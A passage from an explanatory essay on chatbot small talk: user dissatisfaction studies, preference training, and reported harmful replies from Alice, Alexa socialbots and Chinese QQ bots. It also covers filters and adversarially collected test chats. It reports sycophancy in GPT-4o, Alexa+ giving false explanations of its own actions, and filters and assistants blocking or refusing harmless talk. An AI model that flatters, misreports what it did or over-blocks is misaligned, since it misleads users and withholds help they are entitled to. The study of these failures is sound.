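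The film module was mostly scripted. It prompted the user to name a movie and give an opinion of it, then added a fun fact and moved on to one of the actors. Another module used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to turn Wikipedia passages into chatty sentences, and sometimes got the facts wrong.

A module called Neural Chat discussed everyday life and feelings. It opened with a handwritten question, then used GPT-2 to generate its replies. The model had been further trained on conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds with sympathy. For each turn, it generated 20 replies. The software discarded repetitive ones, kept those containing a question and chose the longest. If fewer than a third of the 20 contained a question, the software treated this as a sign that the model had little left to add and passed the conversation to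 another module. Neural Chat discussions lasted an average of 2.75 bot turns. The team deliberately kept them short because the model eventually generated questions that made no sense.

Users rated the bot 3.6 out of 5 on average, and half of the conversations ended within 2 minutes 16 seconds. Among the modules for general conversation, those with more scripted content tended to go with higher ratings. The scripting may not be the cause, since people who like talking about movies may also rate more generously, but the correlation fits the team's caution about letting the model talk at length.

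### What users complained about

See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied 393,841 Neural Chat exchanges, each consisting of the conversation so far, the model's reply and the user's response. To find dissatisfied responses, they hand-labeled 3,240 user remarks and built a classifier that compared new remarks with the labeled ones. It gave these estimates:

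| What the user expressed | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Wish to end the conversation | 3.68% |
| Confusion about the bot's meaning | 2.28% |
| Obscene or offensive language | 1.54% |
| Wish to change the topic | 0.59% |
| Criticism of the bot | 0.56% |
| Complaint that the bot misheard or ignored them | 0.24% |
| Objection on privacy grounds | 0.11% |
| Complaint about repetition | 0.03% |
| Any of these | 11.56% |

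Some apparent complaints are just users ending the conversation, as everyone eventually does. The bigger problem is that users often don't complain when the bot makes an error. In a random sample of 100 exchanges, an annotator who could not see the user's response found at least one error in 53 of the model's replies. Only 8 of those 53 replies led to dissatisfaction in the user's next response. Most users carried on, and some tried to help. One explained to the bot that cleaning a room means picking things up and putting them away.

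A maker who counts complaints will therefore miss most of the errors. The sample is small, so the true error rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the annotators were team members because Amazon's privacy rules barred outsiders from seeing the conversations. But neither limitation is enough to explain the gap between 53 and 8.

In 22 of the 100 exchanges, even the annotator found the user's last remark unclear because of background noise, speech recognition errors or ambiguity. The model then tended to respond as if the user had said something more predictable. This problem is particular to voice, and a better text generator can't entirely fix it.

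In the 69 exchanges where the user's remark was clear and the user had shown no earlier dissatisfaction, 46.4% of the bot's replies still had an error. The most common errors were faulty assumptions (17.4%) and questions that the user had already answered (15.9%). In the paper's opening example, a user's cat has thrown up on the couch, and the bot asks whether the user got a new cat.

Repetition annoyed users most, and it was a statistically significant predictor of six of the eight kinds of dissatisfaction, including quitting. The Stanford AI Lab reports that users also complained about the bot's constant questions, which resulted from its rule for choosing replies. In later experiments, users took more control of the conversation when the bot asked fewer questions.

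See and Manning also tried to use the complaints to improve the bot's replies. They trained a model to predict whether a reply would cause dissatisfaction and had it choose from 20 candidates in 270 conversations where a good reply was possible. An evaluator preferred its choice to a random alternative in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%, with no preference in the rest. The gain was real but modest. The model had learned mainly to detect when a user was already annoyed. Across conversations, its scores had practically no correlation with the bot's errors, because it had learned from users' reactions and users had let most of the errors pass.

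The next version of the bot did no better with the public. It received an average rating of 3.58 and placed second among nine bots, according to a later paper with the same main title, *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022).

### From picking replies to training the model

See and Manning expected much larger models to make very different errors, and they were right. Size was only part of the reason. Developers also changed what they trained the models to do. In instruction training, a model learns from requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. A common formula for the chance that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is

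*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two scores. A lead of one point means that people choose *a* about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. XiaoIce's ranker could only choose among finished replies, whereas preference training builds the judges' taste into the model that writes them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without that training.

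Fluent replies are now so common that *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) takes them as its starting point and studies how to detect when users are dissatisfied with them. Its test uses text chats in which users reported whether they were dissatisfied, and a detector has to infer this from their next message. The detector is only partly successful, and a change in how the person writes seems to be one useful clue. Chirpy's users could hear that the question about the new cat made no sense, but listeners have no such cue when a fluent answer contains a wrong date.

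### Guessing, agreeing and posing as human

Wrong dates are still a problem. In See and Manning's study, "hallucination" mostly meant referring to things nobody had mentioned, but today it usually means stating invented facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes hallucination to training and tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

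OpenAI published figures alongside that paper for two of its models on short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and declined 52%. The two were right about equally often, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Both models are now old, and an assistant that looks things up should do better than either. The incentive to guess is harder to remove from small talk, where "I don't know" is dull to hear. XiaoIce's makers avoided that phrase in their prewritten fallback replies. Assistants can also make things up during tasks, as with the nonexistent speakers that Alexa+ engineers described in late 2025.

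Another fault is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Preference training can cause it directly, because people often like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. Sycophancy has the same structure as the diet example at the start of this section, with human approval in place of cosine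 similarity.

Agreement may not be necessary to keep people talking. Chirpy Cardinal's opinion module, which drew on tweets that staff had vetted, sometimes disagreed with users about harmless subjects such as cats. Paranjape and colleagues then asked users whether they wanted to keep sharing opinions. The share who said yes was 58.7% both when the bot always agreed and when it asked for the user's reasons before disagreeing. It fell to 52.7% when the bot disagreed at first and then switched to the user's view. People may accept disagreement about cats more readily than about personal subjects such as their marriages, so the result isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to test polite disagreement before assuming that it drives users away.

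Some of Chirpy Cardinal's handwritten openings also described human experiences it hadn't had, such as a walk outside in the fresh air or missing its friends. Users gave longer answers about their feelings after these openings than when the bot simply asked. XiaoIce's persona served a similar purpose. The makers of both products chose to include these claims to human experience and could have removed them.

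A language model can also describe itself as if it were a person without being told to, because it learned from text that people wrote about their own lives. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Although its instructions described it as a digital agent, Claude at one point told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

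## Published failures of small-talk modules

Most of the errors See and Manning found in Chirpy Cardinal's replies were mundane, such as asking a question the user had already answered. The evidence for the shocking voice assistant replies that newspapers report ranges from a company's confirmation to a single user's screenshot, and often nobody outside the company knows for certain which component produced the reply.

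### Alice and the "enemies of the people"

In October 2017, about two weeks after the launch of Yandex's assistant Alice, a Facebook user named Darya Chermoshanskaya posted conversations with it about Stalin's terror, shootings, relationships with children and suicide, according to The Telegraph's *Russian AI chatbot found supporting Stalin and violence two weeks after launch* (2017). In one, the user told Alice that Russia had enemies of the people, the Stalinist label for those the state imprisoned or killed. Alice replied that there are people and there are "non-people". When the user asked whether they could be shot, Alice answered, "They must be!" It also described its feelings about the Gulag, the Soviet labor camp system, as positive. EWDN's *After praising stalinism, Yandex's AI assistant takes on Putin*, citing The Telegraph, adds that Alice told people to oppose gay marriage and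 put up with domestic violence.

These replies almost certainly came from the neural chit-chat engine, because no task skill deals with the Gulag. Yandex had not explained the logic behind Alice's odder answers when Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa* appeared that month. But the replies look like the output of a system that chooses responses by how well they fit the conversation, as a retrieval module does. Each one is short, stays on the subject and goes along with the user's tone. When the user asked whether Alice had understood the question about the Gulag, it answered, "Of course I did," which is what people usually say when asked this.

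Yandex apologized to the user on Facebook and said in a press statement that it had tested and filtered Alice's replies for many months before the release, that Alice had offended users "in a few cases among its widespread use", and that it would stop any reply that users flagged from appearing again. The company had expected trouble of this kind. In *The Yandex Chatbot* (2017), a Chatbots Magazine interview from just after the launch, Bilenko described advance filtering, a way for users to flag bad replies, and blocklists of terms and phrases, though a blocklist would be unlikely to catch "They must be!" because the words are so ordinary.

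The press coverage relies largely on one person's posts. Chermoshanskaya supplied the premise and the vocabulary, then asked a string of yes-or-no questions, which an agreeable system will tend to answer with yes. She may also have left duller conversations out of her posts. *Incident 58* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists only five reports, one of which is the launch interview. A long English transcript appears in Infowars' *Russian AI Chatbot Found Supporting Stalin, Violence After Launch* (2017), but that article is an American conspiracy site's rewrite of a Telegraph story, and it misattributes Microsoft's chatbot Tay to Google. Still, Yandex apologized for the case and didn't dispute the replies, so the conversations are very probably genuine. People also ask leading questions in ordinary conversation, and someone who admires Stalin would ask much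 the same ones in earnest.

Other replies from Alice's first days needed less prompting. When a user wanted a new iPhone but had no money, Alice suggested stealing one. The user objected that this was a crime, and Alice replied, "No one will know." The evidence for this exchange is a screenshot on Twitter. The science site N+1 set two phones running Alice to talk to each other. After some vague exchanges about tomorrow and hope, one phone said that there is always a way out, and the next line was "Through the window." Nobody was leading the conversation at that point. Each line plausibly answers the one before it, but together they sound like a suggestion of suicide.

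Outsiders can't easily check such reports. Yandex's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, said that Alice could give different answers to the same question, so a reader who repeats the question from a screenshot and gets a harmless reply hasn't disproved the report.

### "He knows no other way"

In the summer of 2018, users posted Alice's answers to hostile questions about Vladimir Putin. Asked why Putin lies, Alice replied that "he knows no other way" and had become president by accident. When asked why he is a thief, it cited rumors of a $300 billion fortune and the story that he had pocketed an American businessman's Super Bowl ring, according to Meduza's *A Russian-speaking virtual assistant briefly rips into Vladimir Putin* (2018).

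The source of these answers is less clear than in 2017. They are much longer than "They must be!", and the answer about theft refers to a "newly elected president", which sounds like it came from an old article or forum post. Alice could have retrieved it through either the chat module or search.

By the morning of August 6, Alice had stopped answering and instead told users, "There's no point in getting into this, trust me," or offered to search the internet. Yandex didn't respond to Meduza's calls. The original replies again come from users' posts, but the sudden change is some evidence that they were real and that somebody at Yandex had acted on them.

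The fault in Alice's answers about Putin is harder to identify. The questions assumed that he lies and steals, and Alice went along with them, much as it had with the remarks about enemies of the people. Many listeners would have found these answers fair, but they were politically dangerous for a Russian company, and the new evasive replies removed that danger.

Voice assistants have also drawn complaints for refusing to answer political questions. In May 2024, Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's presidential human rights council, said he was outraged that neither Alice nor its rival Marusya would answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" or "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). Fadeyev pointed out that ChatGPT does answer. In its first weeks, Alice had answered a television channel's question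 about who owned Crimea with "It's yours." SAN's *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions* reports that when Thomas Kent, a professor at Columbia University, later asked Alice whether Russia was a democracy, it replied that it didn't understand the topic.

### "Kill your foster parents"

In 2017, an Alexa Prize socialbot told an Amazon customer, through Alexa, "Kill your foster parents". The customer wrote a harsh review on Amazon's website, calling the experience "a whole new level of creepy". People familiar with Amazon's inquiry told Reuters that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context (Dastin, 2018).

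A student team at Heriot-Watt University in Scotland trained its bot on Reddit comments, and the bot developed a nasty personality. The team added rules to keep it away from risky subjects, but it still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to a customer, according to the team's leader. Another socialbot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper", which are inoffensive on their own. A person familiar with that incident thought it almost impossible for a machine-learning model to catch such a case.

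Amazon gave the teams filtering tools, scanned transcripts and shut down offending bots until the students fixed them. Three people told Dastin that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had occasionally ordered a shutdown himself. According to another account, Bezos had also approved trying the bots on customers, and Amazon accepted the risk of public blunders so that Alexa would improve faster. Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, admitted that the company was "mostly reacting at this stage", partly because what people find offensive changes over time.

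Amazon declined to discuss the individual cases but called them "quite rare", given that millions of customers had used the socialbots. Three finalists alone had held 1.7 million conversations between August and November 2018.

The evidence for these cases is better than the evidence for Alice. Most of Dastin's sources are anonymous, but he had several, and some knew what Amazon's inquiry had found, so they could explain what caused a reply as well as quote it. The leader of the Heriot-Watt team described its case. Amazon disputed how much the cases mattered, but Dastin reports no denial that they happened.

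Bad source material explains only part of these failures. Wikipedia's article on masturbation is a good article, but it was unsuitable to read aloud to someone making conversation. The teams could also use Washington Post articles under a licensing deal, and an early version of Alana, Heriot-Watt's bot, read out one that included the line "Santa Claus is definitely dead." Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, give this as an example of content that is inappropriate only for some listeners, in this case children. Cleaner source material would have prevented the remark about foster parents, but probably not the one about Santa Claus.

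The same Reuters investigation also reported a hacker's attack on one of the socialbots, which is a separate kind of risk.

### "My China dream is to go to America"

In the summer of 2017, users of QQ, a Chinese messaging app with more than 800 million users, could talk to two chatbots, BabyQ and Xiaobing (the Chinese name of Microsoft's XiaoIce). When a user wrote "Long Live the Communist Party", BabyQ replied, "Do you think such corrupt and incapable politics can last a long time?", according to Oppenheim (2017), in *Chinese chatbots deleted after criticising the ruling Communist Party*. Xiaobing told users that its China dream was to go to America. The "Chinese dream" is one of President Xi Jinping's slogans. Xiaobing, which had the persona of a teenage girl, answered another question about patriotism by saying that it was having its period and wanted a rest.

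Neither maker identified the component responsible. An analyst at the consultancy Forrester blamed learning from the internet without clear enough guidelines. That is plausible for Xiaobing, since XiaoIce's makers first filled its store of replies with exchanges from social networks and forums, but the analyst worked for neither maker.

Tencent, which owns QQ, removed both bots. *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017), a Financial Times story carried by BusinessLIVE, says that BabyQ was unavailable on Wednesday, August 2, while Xiaobing was still online. By Friday, Darrow (2017) was reporting in *Uh Oh* that both were gone. Xiaobing's QQ page showed a maintenance message. Liu, in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, writes that it was unclear whether Tencent was censoring itself or following a government order. Turing Robot, the Beijing company that had developed BabyQ with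 Tencent, said it didn't know about the removal.

It is well established that Tencent withdrew the bots, but their exact replies are less certain. Xiaobing's remark about America comes from a screenshot on Weibo, a Chinese social network. According to later reports, BabyQ answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party, but BusinessLIVE attributes this answer to a test bot on Turing Robot's website. The two bots may have run on the same software, but a reply on a developer's test page is not quite equivalent to one given to QQ's users.

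In most countries, nobody would have withdrawn a chatbot for these remarks. A maker that sells one small-talk module in several markets therefore can't use the same definition of failure in all of them.

### Alexa+ in 2026

In 2026, Amazon confirmed two faults in Alexa+ that were first noticeable from the sound. In one, a speaker began making breathing and guttural noises in June while a user was counting numbers with their children, according to Android Authority's *Alexa is scaring the heck out of one family* (2026). Amazon traced the fault to the text-to-speech engine, which handled ordinary replies but not long sequences such as lists of numbers. The company was rolling out a fix by July 2, Android Authority reported in *Alexa no longer sounds possessed, as Amazon fixes bizarre noises* (2026).

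The small-talk module doesn't seem to have caused the noises, but the assistant's conversation made the episode worse. When the user asked about the noises, Alexa reportedly blamed the user's surroundings. A language model that writes an assistant's words may have no information about how they sounded, but it can still produce an explanation.

In September and early October, users reported that Alexa+ repeated the syllable "la" for several minutes. Some blamed a recent update, according to McNeal (2026) in *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*. The fault could begin during small talk. PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát* reports that it started while one person was discussing plans for a Star Trek-inspired area in the virtual world Second Life. Amazon confirmed the bug, said it affected a small number of Alexa+ users and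 began work on a fix. The cause was still unknown on October 8, when Ben (2026) wrote in *Alexa+ hängt fest* that Alexa could not explain its singing afterward. Either the language model or the speech engine could have been stuck.

Other reports rest on individual users' accounts. Early in 2026, someone reported that Alexa+ had switched on a light without a request and then insisted that the user had asked for it, although there was no record of a recent voice command. Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user* and TechRadar covered the story. The assistant's sarcasm annoyed the user further, and others reported similar experiences. A light can come on for many reasons, including a forgotten routine or another person in the house, but the false explanation is more relevant to the risks of small talk. When one system both acts and chats, people ask it why it acted, and unless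 it checks the activity log, it may make up a plausible answer.

BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (2026) collects stranger claims from Reddit. One user reported asking for the time and hearing, "Have you ever considered donating your blood? Like all of your blood?" The same user said that Alexa explained the Illuminati when asked about a notification, and that the speaker had begun to answer only in English and in a different voice. That could point to a changed setting, a prank or a real fault, and BGR offers no recording or comment from Amazon. Ghosh (2026), in *Woman Says Her Kid Was Asking Alexa Questions About Pokemon*, relays a mother's unconfirmed allegation that Alexa became too personal with a child.

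Amazon may have confirmed the noises partly because anyone could check them by asking Alexa to count and listening to the result. A single odd remark is much harder to reproduce and more embarrassing to admit. The confirmed list may therefore overrepresent comical audio faults, even if most problems are of other kinds.

Press attention is uneven across products too. McNeal mentions that Google's Gemini had just been refusing to answer questions in Android Auto, the company's software for cars, but those refusals involved neither small talk nor a home speaker. A lack of headlines about Gemini for Home or the current Alice would be weak evidence that they behave well, because coverage depends on how many people use a product, how readily they post about it and whether a journalist reads their language.

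### Starting, agreeing and advising

Dinan and colleagues divide harmful replies into three kinds. In the "instigator" effect, the system itself produces harmful content. They also call this the Tay effect, after the chatbot that Microsoft shut down in March 2016 because of its offensive language. In the "yea-sayer" effect, the system agrees with something harmful that the user has said, or otherwise responds badly to it. In the "impostor" effect, the system gives unsafe advice when someone's safety is at stake.

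| Reply | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Alice: "Steal it" | Instigator |
| Alexa socialbot: "Kill your foster parents" | Instigator |
| Alexa socialbots on sex | Instigator, if the listener didn't want it |
| Alice on shooting "enemies of the people" | Yea-sayer |
| Alice on domestic violence | Yea-sayer or impostor |
| Alice on Putin, BabyQ on the Communist Party | None of the three |
| Alexa+ on the light | None of the three |

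The reports on Alice's answers about domestic violence leave out wording needed to judge them. The Telegraph says that Alice responded positively to questions about domestic violence, which suggests it agreed with a user who approved of it. EWDN says that Alice told people to put up with it, which would be dangerous advice for a user who was being beaten at home.

The political cases don't fit these categories well. Dinan and colleagues treat controversial opinions separately, as sensitive content that an organization may want to avoid to protect its reputation. BabyQ was, if anything, the opposite of a yea-sayer, because it contradicted a user who had praised the Party.

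The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data became less offensive but still responded badly to abuse. Filtering can reduce the offensive content a system introduces, but it won't remove "I agree with you!", which is harmless on its own. To detect when that is the wrong reply, the system has to interpret what the user has just said. Dinan and colleagues also cite an estimate that 5% to 30% of what users say to such systems is abusive, which gives the systems many chances to reply badly, though Chirpy Cardinal's users were far less abusive than that.

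None of the small-talk cases above is a clear example of the impostor effect. Dinan and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment on Siri, an assistant built for tasks. A participant asked how many drinks were safe while taking the painkiller OxyContin. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that it was fine to drink until then. The researchers judged that acting on this could have been fatal. Siri had given no advice; the danger arose because it misrouted the question and the participant interpreted the alarm too hopefully.

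That exchange became known because a research assistant was in the room and asked what the participant had understood. Nobody would have posted it as a shocking screenshot, because setting an alarm sounds ordinary. Bad advice from small-talk modules may be missing from the news for the same reason. A listener notices at once that "Kill your foster parents" is wrong, but someone who follows mistaken advice given in a calm tone may never connect it with its consequences.

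### How rare is "quite rare"?

Incident reports prove that a failure can happen. They can't give its rate, because the number of published cases depends on three things. If a product holds *N* conversations, a share *f* of them contains a shocking reply and people publish a share *r* of those, the expected number of published cases is

published cases = *N* × *f* × *r*

The same number of published cases can result from very different failure rates. Suppose five shocking replies are published from 1.7 million conversations. If people publish one such reply in ten, there were about 50 in all, or one in every 34,000 conversations. If they publish one in a thousand, there were about 5,000, or one in every 340 conversations, and Amazon's description of "quite rare" would be generous rather than fair.

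Nobody knows *r*, but it is probably small. Chirpy Cardinal's users did not complain about most of its errors, and writing to a newspaper or posting a screenshot takes much more effort than complaining aloud to the device. People are more likely to make that effort over a remark about murder than over a silly question about a cat.

The share also changes over time. A product that has just made the news attracts people who try to provoke it, so reports can rise while the failure rate falls. This makes it risky to compare Alice in 2017 with Alexa+ in 2026, or either with an assistant that fewer people use.

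A single reviewer can roughly estimate how often an assistant completes tasks correctly. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology writer pogueman gave the assistant 135 tasks and found that it got about half of them right. The reviewer chose the tasks, so an ordinary household may see a different rate, but the figure counts successes as well as failures. A similar test of small talk would find many clumsy replies but almost certainly miss the shocking ones. At a rate of one shocking reply per 34,000 conversations, a reviewer who held 135 conversations would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing one.

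Dinan and colleagues likewise say that their safety tests can reveal particular errors but can't prove that there are none. A random sample of real conversations can at least put an upper limit on the rate of shocking replies. If reviewers read *n* conversations and find no shocking reply, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 contains a shocking reply, they would have to read about 300,000 without finding one. Amazon had more than enough conversations for this, but reading that many is a lot of work, and only a company with access to the transcripts can do it.

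## Filters on what the assistant hears and says

Makers try to stop shocking replies before anyone hears them, since few will read 300,000 conversations to show that such replies are rare. Engineers can filter the text that a small-talk module learns from, check what the user says, block whole topics, check the reply, and replace a bad reply with a prewritten one. After launch, users can report what got through. Every layer misses some harmful replies and blocks some good ones, and makers have published far more about the harmful replies missed than about the good ones blocked.

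### Cleaning the source material

XiaoIce's makers filter each remark-and-reply pair before it enters the store. Zhou and colleagues label the pair with details such as its topic and emotion, and keep it only if the reply is empathetic and fits XiaoIce's persona. They also remove pairs that contain personal information, garbled code, inappropriate content or spelling mistakes. But a reply can pass all these checks and still be bad advice, like the one that invited a user with stomach pain to come and chat.

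A generator is harder to clean up than a store of replies because it can compose a bad sentence from harmless parts. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried two ways of cleaning the Reddit comments on which they trained small chat models at Facebook. One removed every exchange that a safety classifier flagged, leaving 70% of the data. The other removed all comments by authors with more than 12% of their posts flagged, leaving 30%. An automatic classifier then checked the models' replies to Reddit conversations. It flagged 15.9% of replies from a model trained on uncleaned data, 11.1% after removing authors and 5.8% after removing exchanges. Removing authors discarded more text but helped less, apparently because many people who are usually civil sometimes post something nasty.

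A model trained on cleaned data can still respond badly to abuse, sometimes by copying the user's words. Xu and colleagues therefore tried leaving hostile remarks in the data and replacing the replies. In one example, a person says "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" The original reply is hateful in return, and the replacement is an offer to talk about Party City, a chain of party-supply stores. This training made a larger model noticeably safer, but a separate filter on the finished replies worked better.

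### Eight hundred forbidden words

The simplest way to screen what a user says is with a blocklist. Amazon's Alexa Prize staff had a list of about 800 words covering profanity, hate, sex and insults. *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 5,929 remarks from a chatbot competition. Human annotators had marked 1,517 of them as sensitive, including "tell me something dirty" and "you're stupid". Almost all the remarks the list flagged were sensitive, but it caught only 24.6% of the sensitive ones.

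The filter's overall accuracy was 80.6%, but one that never blocked anything would have scored 74.4%, because about three-quarters of the remarks were harmless.

A word list misses so much because harm often depends on context, and the words themselves may be ordinary. "They must be!" is harmless after "Are the cookies ready?" and appalling after a question about shooting people. "Santa Claus is the most elaborate lie ever told" is a problem only if a child is listening. Sarcasm can turn a compliment into an insult, and news events can make a place name sensitive overnight.

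Adding words to a blocklist catches more insults but can also block harmless speech. Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) report this problem with words such as "ugly" and "devil" in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*. Without "ugly", for example, the list missed "They are fat and ugly", but with it the assistant couldn't discuss *The Ugly Duckling*.

To build a better detector for the student teams, Amazon needed labeled examples of every kind of sensitive remark. It had no large set of these, so its engineers used the blocklist to find some. They ranked more than 5,000 Reddit communities by the share of their words that were on the list, then trained a first model on comments from the 144 worst communities and 2,802 of the cleanest. A comment from a hostile community counted as sensitive even if it contained no listed word, so the model could learn to recognize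 hostile remarks that contain no swearing.

For the second stage, they trained another model on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labeled for toxicity. They used this model and the blocklist to pick 10 million comments from the worst communities and 10 million from the cleanest. They trained the final detector on those 20 million comments.

| Detector | Sensitive remarks caught | Harmless remarks passed |
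|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 24.6% | 99.9% |
| Model trained on Wikipedia comments | 41.0% | 99.9% |
| First-stage Reddit model | 85.4% | 95.0% |
| Final detector | 92.0% | 97.0% |

The final detector was 96% accurate overall. It caught the Santa Claus sentence, which the other three missed. None of the four caught "You've done so well for someone with your education level."

The detector also flagged "Jerusalem is the capital of Israel". Amazon's engineers count this as a success because the subject is contentious even though the sentence contains no offensive word. But a student who says it while doing geography homework might consider the flag a mistake. The detector's score depends on what the annotators considered sensitive, and they did not hear the speaker's tone or anything else happening in the room.

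The teams added their own filters, and several checked their bots' replies for profanity. One team, Eve, sorted its blocklist into plainly offensive words, words that often appear in offensive talk, and words that offend only some people. The bot would discuss the last group only with the user's permission. That rule is sensible for one listener but weaker in a shared kitchen, where people who haven't given permission may also hear the bot.

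Amazon still supplied a detector in the 2019–20 competition. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, Gabriel, Liu and colleagues report that annotators judged 8.6% of the top-rated bot's replies irrelevant or inappropriate, compared with 10.9% for the previous winner. That measure combines confused answers with obscene ones, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector worked.

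### Closing off a topic

Some subjects cause trouble even when everyone is polite. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and dating, using data from Reddit communities devoted to each topic. Their bot changed the subject when either the user or the bot itself brought up one of these topics.

The classifier recognized 88.5% of test remarks about politics and 70.8% of those about medical advice, but only 32.1% of those about sex and dating, probably because the posts from pornographic communities in its training data don't much resemble conversations about relationships. An ordinary safety classifier can't recognize these topics reliably. It flagged fewer than 10% of the same remarks, since most talk about religion or medicine isn't offensive.

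In ordinary, friendly chats, the bot with the topic classifier changed the subject in 8% of its replies. When people compared its conversations with those of the unfiltered bot, 63% preferred the unfiltered bot for a long conversation. That preference disappeared when the researchers combined the topic classifier with a safety classifier, and they say they don't know why.

### Checking the reply

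The reply filter has an advantage over all the earlier layers because it checks the sentence the user is about to hear. Xu and colleagues added one to BlenderBot, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot.

Researchers first tried blocking listed words as the model generated replies. A classifier had flagged 10.0% of the unfiltered bot's replies to Reddit conversations. This fell to 9.1% with one word list and 7.9% with another. The model still said much the same things, using words that weren't blocked.

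The researchers next used trained classifiers to check both the user's remark and the bot's reply. To create a hard test, they paid people to chat with several bots and goad them into saying something unacceptable. At first the workers tended to swear at the bots, which existing filters detected easily. When they were told to ask open questions about sensitive subjects, the workers used less bad language and got more unacceptable replies. The researchers collected 5,784 of these conversations, set some aside for testing, and used others to train a classifier on the tricks that had worked.

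The final test consisted of 180 hostile conversations. Each system had to write the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable.

| Filter added to BlenderBot | Acceptable replies in the hostile test | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not applicable |
| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 8.0% |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Classifier trained on hostile chats | 94.4% | 0.3% |
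| The same, plus topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% |

The classifier trained on hostile chats gave the most impressive result. With it, the bot gave about 10 bad replies out of 180, compared with 81 without a filter, and the classifier almost never interrupted a friendly conversation. People didn't find the filtered bot significantly less engaging. Adding the topic classifier removed only about four more bad replies, too few to mean much, and made interruptions of friendly chats 16 times as frequent.

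In one test conversation, a person talks about going to the park to take other people's things when they aren't looking. The unfiltered bot answers that this sounds like a lot of fun. A word list or a classifier that checked only the reply would pass that answer. With the new classifier, which checks the remark and the reply together, the bot offers to talk about Cheetos instead.

These results are from 2020, and both chat models and filters have changed a great deal since then. Attacking one's own system and training it on the successful attacks is still useful, but this protects best against attacks similar to those it was trained on.

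### Fifty bad replies and 9,990 good ones

Even a very accurate filter can block more safe replies than unsafe ones when unsafe replies are rare. Suppose a small-talk module produces a million replies, of which 1,000 are unsafe. A filter that catches 95% of the unsafe replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones would block 950 unsafe replies and 9,990 safe ones.

| | Blocked | Spoken | Total |
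|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Safe replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter reduces the number of unsafe replies that people hear from 1,000 to 50, but it also blocks 9,990 good ones. More than nine out of ten blocked replies are fine. The filter may still be worthwhile, since a pointless change of subject does far less harm than a remark about killing one's foster parents. But that depends on how common unsafe replies are. If a better model produced only 100 of them, the same filter would stop 95 and still block about 10,000 good replies.

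A filter with the error rates of Amazon's 2018 detector would let through 80 unsafe replies and block 29,970 good ones. Those rates were measured on users' remarks, so they could differ for the assistant's replies.

A second filter would catch half of the remaining 50 only if its mistakes differed from the first filter's. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same sarcastic sentences, and using both blocks more good replies than using either one alone.

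Current classifiers face the same trade-off. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of recent safety classifiers on examples from 17 existing benchmarks. One classifier, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, has a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe. When the researchers counted that category as unsafe, Qwen3Guard caught 87.9% of unsafe texts of about 250 words and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard caught 56.5% and wrongly flagged 3.6%. Benchmark examples are probably harder than everyday small talk, so false alarms should be less frequent at home. The maker still has to choose between these settings, and can't do so by benchmark score alone.

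### From three turns to twenty-three

A small risk per reply grows over a conversation. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is

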